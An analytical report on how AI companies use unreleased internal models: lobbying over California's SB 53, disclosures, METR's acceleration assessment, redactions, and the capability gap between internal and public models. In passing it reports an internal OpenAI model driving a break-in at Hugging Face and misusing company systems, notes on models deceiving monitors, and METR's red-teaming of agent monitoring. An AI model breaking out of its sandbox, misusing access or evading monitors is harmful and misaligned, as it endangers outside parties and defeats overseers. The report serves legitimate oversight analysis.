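Lobbying could show how much companies care about keeping internal models away from regulators, and the clearest record of it comes from SB 53. As it stood in July 2025, the bill would have required large developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies could have chosen the schedule and removed trade secrets and sensitive security details.

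By September, legislators had removed that duty. Companies had to send the state only summaries of the assessments, which the state would keep confidential. The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify who asked for it.

Industry groups objected to publication in general. BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued in August 2025 that publishing safety protocols could itself create security risks. The Chamber of Progress, another technology group, warned that detailed reports on released models would expose business strategies and might drive responsible developers out of California. In its letter, the group also criticized an outdated threshold of $100 million in computing costs, although the bill by then used 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

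The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet then criticised even the confidential version. In a joint letter, they called it "unnecessary" to report on internal use every three months and said the state would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. The security worry is reasonable because a description of an unreleased model's dangers could help an attacker. The legislature kept the summaries and the three-month default but let companies propose another reasonable schedule.

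Among the frontier developers, Anthropic supported the September bill, including the summaries. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The request covered state AI rules in general and did not single out internal use.

The move from publication to confidential summaries slightly strengthened the incentive that critics worry about. The July text would have required companies to publish assessments of both their released and their internal models, while the final law requires this only when they release a model. A company that values secrecy therefore gains more by keeping a model internal than it would have under the July text, even though its compliance costs have fallen.

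Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident, which may matter more. The July text covered any loss of control that damaged property, and any case outside a test in which a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. The final text covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and deception only if it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. If an internal agent deceived its monitors and did minor damage, the company would have had to report it under the July text, but probably wouldn't under the final one. The final text also drops contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who sees a problem with an internal model has less protection than an employee whose job is to manage such risks.

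New York then moved its rules closer to California's. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to approve the RAISE Act only if legislators passed the amendments modelled on SB 53. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This suited companies that wanted one set of rules, but it isn't evidence that they lobbied New York specifically about internal use.

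In Europe, there is clearer evidence that companies had privileged access than that they made specific requests. Euronews (2025) reported on an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, into the drafting of the EU Code. About 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but model developers also had dedicated workshops with the experts leading the work. Fifteen American technology companies attended, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The campaigners concluded that the companies had weakened the rules on advanced AI.

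Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* adds that Meta's chief lobbyist threatened that the company would not sign the Code without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its own participation. Google later signed, but Meta refused. The final Code still covers risks that arise before release, so if the companies privately tried to have internal use removed altogether, they failed.

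### Companies calling for limits

By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly calling for more regulation. On 30 November Amodei urged Congress to pass binding rules, some of which would restrict how a company uses its own models. VandeHei and Allen report several similar calls from the same week. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said companies should prove that their safeguards work before each new stage. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

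These calls don't fit well with the idea that the companies mainly want to keep internal models outside the law. Amodei's proposals would cover models before release, and OpenAI's limits would cover what a company builds as well as what it sells. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic had already given a commercial reason for wanting such laws. It wrote that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. A company that already does this work would lose little if a law required its rivals to do it too.

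David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, particularly if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

Sacks is right that fixed costs are harder on small companies. A €1.4 million bill that is trivial for Anthropic could ruin a start-up. This matters less under a law like SB 53, which places its main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. His argument also weakens the case that compliance costs lead companies to keep frontier models internal. If the largest developers can easily absorb the costs, they have little reason to give up sales to avoid them.

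A better reason for scepticism is that asking for a law carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to pass one. Amodei published his first call for binding limits on 12 September, and Altman agreed within hours. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. A company can sincerely want a strict law that binds all its rivals and still fight a weaker one that would make it disclose its own secrets. Opposition in Sacramento focused on publication, deadlines and penalties, so the companies' response to a detailed bill on internal use will be better evidence of their intentions than their essays are.

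## What companies have disclosed about their internal systems

How much AI companies tell outsiders about their internal models also helps show their intentions. Some facts became public in documents required by law, others because a company chose to publish them, and a few because a model had caused trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of the detail, and outsiders have been able to check only part of it.

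### Disclosures the law required

AI laws have made little information about internal models public. California keeps the risk summaries that companies submit confidential and requires a public report only when a model is released. The system cards for Mythos Preview and Astra described earlier use by staff, but Anthropic and OpenAI included this information voluntarily.

Securities law has led to more disclosure, because a company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic stated in its S-1 filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

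Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew attention to a more important statement in the S-1. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
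- The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

Investors received a clear warning about research automation. If California's law had been the only requirement, Anthropic could have presented its assessment of the risks from internal use only in a confidential summary.

Securities law is a poor substitute for AI law, though, because it mainly applies to companies that sell shares to the public and covers only facts that matter to investors. A dangerous internal model might matter a great deal to investors in Anthropic, whose whole business is AI, but much less to investors in Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

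### Figures the companies chose to publish

Before the S-1, Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much finished code a day into the shared code base in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the figure measured quantity rather than quality and was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

The rise from 8 times to over 45 times in one quarter is a reason for more caution. The first figure described a typical engineer, while the second may be an average, which a few people running large numbers of agents could raise substantially. A July note by a METR researcher (METR, 2026) lists reasons why a large increase in code might produce a much smaller increase in progress. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. Engineers may also be using AI to write low-value programs that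 nobody would have bothered to write before, or using it because they enjoy it.

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much faster they work with AI, and a figure of about four times for Mythos Preview drew criticism from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to state more precisely what it believed and suggested that a third party survey the staff instead. METR (2026) noted in May that public estimates of AI's effect on productivity were generally larger in surveys than in field experiments. METR still thought surveys useful, because they are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't.

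By October, the reported speedups were even larger. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if those answers were right, Anthropic's research as a whole would not be 12 times faster. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with five spent writing code and five waiting for a training run. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the experiment takes 5.4 days, so the work as a whole goes less than twice as fast. METR's July note includes a guess that overall research would reach double speed when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

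Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is closer to what critics of internal deployment worry about. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude is choosing what to try next, the company is delegating research decisions as well as the work of carrying them out. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own work.

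People already base forecasts on such figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, which seems doubtful because a company would normally start with the easiest ones.

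In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

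The 46% is a share of only the tasks that OpenAI researchers handed to an agent. Staff presumably don't give an agent work they expect it to fail at, which raises the rate. But they may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the doubling since March would understate how much the agents have improved.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
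| Over 90% of code contributions | September 2026 | Code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | No measure of how important the code is |
| Over 45 times as much code a day | Third quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Code contributed per engineer at Anthropic | Quantity, not quality |
| About 12 times faster | October 2026 | Anthropic staff's view of their own speed | Informal emoji votes |
| 26% of research and development | August 2026 | Work at Anthropic that Claude led under supervision | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
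| 46% of tasks | October 2026 | Tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents finished without help | Researchers chose which tasks to hand over |

### What OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI did not choose when to reveal the model at the centre of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in. The company first attributed the incident to a combination of models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". Its president, Greg Brockman, then told Fortune that OpenAI had mentioned two models but that the combination consisted of different models. His statement left open whether others were involved.

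Outsiders wanted OpenAI to disclose much more. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had posted 13 points for OpenAI to explore, including whether the models had colluded. The security company Penligent published a table of eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, including what task the agents were doing and why they chose Hugging Face.

By 29 July, OpenAI had changed its description of the unnamed model to "an internal-only prototype", as Fortune (2026) noted. It had also deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked researchers from using it. The new wording matters for regulation because an internal-only model may never trigger the duties that a "pre-release" model soon will.

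The fullest account came on 26 August, about a month after the public questions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its findings on the same day as two independent research firms, but still left some matters undisclosed. OpenAI's investigators concluded that the internal-only research model had been the main driver of the intrusion. They also disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, had misused OpenAI's own systems in a separate test that day. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had noticed signs of trouble beforehand.

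In its technical report, OpenAI also stated that the guardrails it uses on customer-facing systems would have detected the incident as unsafe. The internal model was therefore running with weaker protection than the models available to customers. Turning filters off for such a test is ordinary because they would hide how well the model can hack. But the company then has to rely on isolating the test, and OpenAI's isolation failed. Its planned changes include tighter network controls around research and more monitoring of the models' reasoning.

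OpenAI disclosed all this under unusual pressure. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, investigated and published its own report, so OpenAI's account had to match evidence that another company held. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had no such evidence and perhaps no reason to ask.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less. Google's remarks about its in-house coding assistant and Musk's about Grok show that internal use exists, but not how much research the models do.

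The main outside evidence on Google and Meta is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside the four participating companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the published report.

xAI was not in that group. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in its trial risk assessments, but not xAI. xAI has published a safety policy and signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

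Since then the imbalance has grown. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes reviews of four Anthropic risk reports since October 2025 and tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. It includes no comparable review devoted to Google, Meta or xAI alone. METR is only one evaluator, and these companies may have told officials more than they have told the public. Still, the public has far less information about how much of Google's AI research Gemini does than about how much of Anthropic's Claude does.

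### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest look outsiders have had at how a company uses AI to build AI. It matters because most of what the public knew had come from the companies, as Chan and Huamani (2026) observed in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

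According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It worked from records and interviews with about 15 members of staff. Anthropic offered data on each main stage of training, the computing power used, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

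METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

The main published evidence is a score that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

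That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own figures better reflect real progress. The newest models also score close to full marks on many of Anthropic's tests, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

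Data on newer internal models made a lasting change in Anthropic's pace look more likely. From the public models alone, someone could have argued that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its usual pace. METR could place the internal models on the same timeline as the public ones because Anthropic told it when each model became available to most employees. Companies could publish that date for every internal model with almost no effort, and it would reveal little about how they trained the model.

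METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI Anthropic would make about 1.2 units a year.

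The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". The assessment therefore describes people using AI to do research faster, which is still some way from recursive self-improvement.

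Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This may be the assessment's most worrying conclusion, but readers can't examine the analysis behind it because Anthropic redacted the details.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The result would have been one of the few measurements of whether a company devotes as much computing power to safety as its public statements suggest, though dropping the check doesn't imply that the result would have been embarrassing. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that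 conflict reviewed this person's work.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access allowed it to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

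Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading about how sure the company was. That uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's own threshold is a factor of 2. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the threshold, when the private version showed that it might already have crossed it.

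METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Cotra went further in November, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. She was giving her own opinion, and had neither worked on METR's assessment nor seen the unredacted text.

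Cotra could be wrong because METR and Anthropic use different baselines. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a twofold acceleration on METR's measure would be only about a 1.7-fold acceleration on Anthropic's. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the question without the redacted figures.

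Anthropic's public wording has changed quickly. In the spring it described the overall speed-up from Mythos Preview as "well short of" 2. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September model, estimated at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. By early November the company was telling investors that it might soon reach the threshold. Some of this change must reflect real progress. It also seems likely that lawyers preparing a share sale were less willing to keep reassuring wording than the staff who wrote the risk report.

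METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

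### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

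Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of which methods made Claude improve faster would help rivals do the same, and people who fear an AI race should not want Anthropic to publish it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

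Redactions had been a smaller problem in earlier reviews. In an October 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in internal and external use, was very low but not negligible. METR accepted that report's redactions as justified in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, and METR thought the public lost little from them (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR had no specific redactions to comment on in the February report on automated research, but Anthropic was already relying heavily on evidence that it kept private.

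The change probably has more to do with the subject than with companies becoming more secretive. A company can show that its model doesn't sabotage code without explaining how it trained the model. Evidence about whether research is speeding up mostly shows how to speed it up, so it is commercially valuable. If this explanation is right, companies will redact most heavily when reporting on the danger that internal deployment makes worse.

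Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an evaluator's word isn't enough because the field is still immature. An accountant can verify a company's books because the profession agrees on what they should contain. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. People have to see the evidence and argue about it before they can agree on standards. METR's assessment supports her argument, since even the people who had seen the redacted material did not all reach the same conclusion.

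Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access like an employee's. It compared the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It believes evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

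These terms look better than the ones METR had for its acceleration assessment, when Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. How much better they are depends on what Anthropic considers narrow. The team's first report on research automation will be a good test of that.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Delays matter more than they used to, because if a company produces a new internal model every two or three months, a report published three months late describes a model its staff may no longer be using.

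METR needs the companies' permission to do this work, but not their money. It takes no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An AI company can currently decline to renew an agreement, whereas a bank can't turn away an examiner whose last report it disliked. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

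### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Investors and recruits reward a company that seems to be ahead, but regulators and rivals give it reasons to seem slower, or at least to keep quiet about how it got ahead. Anthropic's figures appear to reflect both incentives. Its loosest measures, such as lines of code and staff opinions, give very large numbers, which appeal to investors. On the one measure tied to a safety threshold, the company chose the more reassuring wording in public.

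METR's assessment came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and its conclusion that the pace of progress had doubled would appeal to investors betting on recursive self-improvement. The conclusion also supported the case for a coordinated slowdown that Amodei had made while METR was working. Anthropic therefore had little to lose by letting METR publish it. But Anthropic didn't control METR's methods or findings, and a company interested only in hype would be unlikely to remove the best evidence for its own acceleration. The simpler explanation for the removal is that Anthropic wanted to keep that evidence from rivals.

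OpenAI's success rates are somewhat more believable because some are unflattering. A company trying only to impress investors would not emphasise that its agents fail three times out of four at writing the code that serves its models. The figures are still based on OpenAI's own estimates, just as the 26% is based on Anthropic's.

Outsiders have tested the companies' claims about monitoring more directly. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research. They also found new weaknesses in the system as it stood up to and including 21 July. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified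 the repairs. These tests are valuable because they don't depend on the companies' own numbers, and because both companies cite monitoring as a reason to trust them with models they won't sell.

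## How far internal models are ahead of public ones

Keeping models in-house matters more when they are far ahead of the ones a company sells. That lead can be measured in months, from the day staff can first use a model to the day outsiders can. It can also be measured in capability, by comparing the company's best internal model with the best one it has on sale on the same day.

The gap between internal and public models can be measured in time or in capability, and the two measures can change separately. Suppose a company's staff get a new model in January that scores 160 on some test, while customers have one that scores 150 and will get the new one in April. The gap is three months, or ten points. If the company releases another model in March that scores 156, the capability gap falls to four points, but customers still wait until April for January's model.

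### How long models stay in-house

The longest known delays between training a model and releasing it mostly began in 2022. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research, but didn't sell a Claude model until March 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, spent about six months testing and adjusting it, and released it in March 2023.

Late in 2022 OpenAI also developed Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. A few partners began testing it about a year later, and when OpenAI described the model in March 2024, it was still not available to the general public. By then OpenAI had been using it for months to produce ChatGPT's preset voices.

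| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Outside access | Time in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023, in a later version | About a year |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months |
| Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Late 2023, for a few partners | About a year |
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | At least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | April 2026, for selected organisations | About six weeks |
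| Claude Fable 5, of the same class | 24 February 2026, as Mythos Preview | 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | At least 47 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None planned as of August | No end date |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Late September 2026 | None by 5 November | At least five weeks |

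Several of these periods are minimums, because companies seldom publish the date their staff got access to a model. The period for o3 starts when OpenAI announced the model's test results, and the version it released four months later differed slightly from the one it had tested. The date for Mythos 5.2 comes from METR (2026), which had recorded its observations on the model by 23 September. Anthropic does track internal access separately from release. A chart of how much code its staff produce, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, marks the two events separately for Mythos Preview.

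The wait before release seems to have shortened, from between seven months and a year in 2022 to between one and four months since. But the table is biased towards short waits, because a wait can be measured only once the company releases the model, and the longest waits may still be going on. There are too few cases in 2026 to show a trend within the year. Amodei's recent decision to push back Anthropic's release schedule suggests the next wait could be longer.

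A model can also be released soon after outsiders hear of it. METR's November assessment listed a "Model 3 Early" among Anthropic's unreleased models. A later METR page identifies this snapshot as Mythos 5.2, which went on sale four days after the assessment came out.

### Anthropic's models on one scale

The best public evidence on the capability gap is a chart in METR's assessment that puts Anthropic's internal and public models on one scale, Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that researchers can use such an index to compare models over periods long enough for any single benchmark to become too easy.

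The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where:

- C is the model's capability, which is the number the index reports.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

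A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a sharpness of 0.15, a model at 170 would therefore score 50%, one at 175 would score 68% and one at 180 would score 82%. If the sharpness were only 0.05, the model at 170 would still score 50%, but the one at 175 would score 56%. A five-point lead can therefore be obvious on some tasks and hard to notice on others.

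Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Few benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (2026), in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速*, reproduced the main figures. Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October 2026. It scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, which are both public. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards.

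### Turning points into months

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post of 24 November on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used the chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models on each day from late February 2026, when an early Mythos Preview reached the company's staff, to late September, when Model 4 did. The average gap was about 5 points. It rises to 5.4 after accounting for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable from the public, and another variant of the calculation gave 4.5.

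At 29 points a year, 5 points takes

5 / 29 × 12 ≈ 2.1 months.

The variants give 1.9 and 2.2 months. On this measure, the public was using models about as capable as those Anthropic's staff had been using two months earlier.

How much time the gap represents depends heavily on the growth rate. At the old pace of 15 points a year, it would be four months of progress. Across METR's full range of estimates for the acceleration, it would be between six weeks and about three and a half months. The old pace looks ordinary, since Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Points on the two scales may not be equivalent, however.

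Brinton's average could also combine an unusually long lead in the spring with a much smaller one afterward. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated from Anthropic's scores that Mythos Preview represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months. At the old pace, half a year is 7.5 points. If that was the gap for the 15 weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, the gap in the remaining 16 weeks would have to be about 2.7 points, or five weeks of progress, for the whole 31 weeks to average 5 points.

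Another reading of the chart, in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) on LessWrong, supports this. Model 2 and Model 3 Early share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress. The post's author suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The gap widened again when Model 4 reached staff, 4.1 points or seven weeks ahead of Opus 5.5.

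Differences this small are close to the limit of what the index can measure. 新智元 reports that METR tested two forecasts against Anthropic's newer models, and even the better one was off by 1.9 points. METR also found that three of the 15 benchmarks Model 4 took had faulty or extremely hard questions. Leaving those out raised Model 4's score by 1.1 points, more than a quarter of its lead over Opus 5.5.

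Brinton's period begins on the day Anthropic gained an exceptional internal model, so a longer period starting in 2025 would probably give a smaller average.

Anthropic chose the benchmarks and ran the tests, so the scores may overstate its models' abilities. This would affect the gap between internal and public models less than the scores themselves, because both sets of scores would be raised, unless Anthropic had tuned its newest models more closely to its own tests.

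For some customers, however, the gap is wider than the index shows. A biologist whose questions trigger Fable's safeguards doesn't get the full ability that the index measures, but Anthropic's researchers may.

No other company has released data that would allow this calculation. OpenAI's internal lead could be two weeks or six months, and Google's is just as uncertain. Google's strongest model is available to a restricted group, so its lead would differ between those customers and the general public.

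### What a few months are worth

Patel's point was that a fixed delay matters more when progress is fast, and METR has measured how fast progress is. Its main measure of improvement is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally found that time horizons were doubling every seven months. For newer models, *METR Time Horizons* reported a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at 3.6 months.

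If an internal model is L months ahead and time horizons double every T months, the internal model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L / T).

| Lead of the internal model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On the same trend, an internal model two months ahead would manage about 40 hours, and one six months ahead about 86. A six-month lead could therefore mean handing a model two weeks of work instead of a few days.

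A company must therefore halve its delays just to keep the gap in capability constant, and this is roughly what has happened. GPT-4 spent seven months in-house, which at the old doubling time gave staff a twofold lead over customers. Staff got access to Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5 went on sale, which at the new doubling time gave them a 1.9-fold lead.

These factors are rough. The trend comes from public models, and companies could be improving faster or slower internally. *METR Time Horizons* also warns that the speed-up might partly reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which AI companies work especially hard on. That matters less here than usual, because much of an internal model's value lies in writing code for AI research.

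*Beware delaying public deployment*, a set of notes from mid-2026, argues that holding a model back for safety widens the gap between internal and public AI unless the company also slows its development. If a company delays both a release and the training of its next model by six weeks, customers wait longer for both models, but the staff's lead needn't grow. Anthropic's recent delays were similar, since they affected training as well as releases.

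### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Tests that models have nearly mastered can't reveal a large lead, but what internal models have achieved elsewhere might. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model also helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

The Riemann proof is unusually good evidence in that mathematicians can check it without access to the model or Anthropic's private data. It shows that by November at least one internal model could contribute to mathematics at the highest level.

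The research version's success is much weaker evidence of a gap. To measure the gap, somebody would have to give a released Claude model the same help from the mathematician, the same computing power and the same number of attempts, and see whether it failed. The research version might have succeeded partly because the company could spend more on running it. If a company and a customer use equally capable models that have a 1% chance of finding a crucial step on each attempt, the company will almost certainly find the step in 500 attempts, while a customer who can afford only five has a chance of about 5%.

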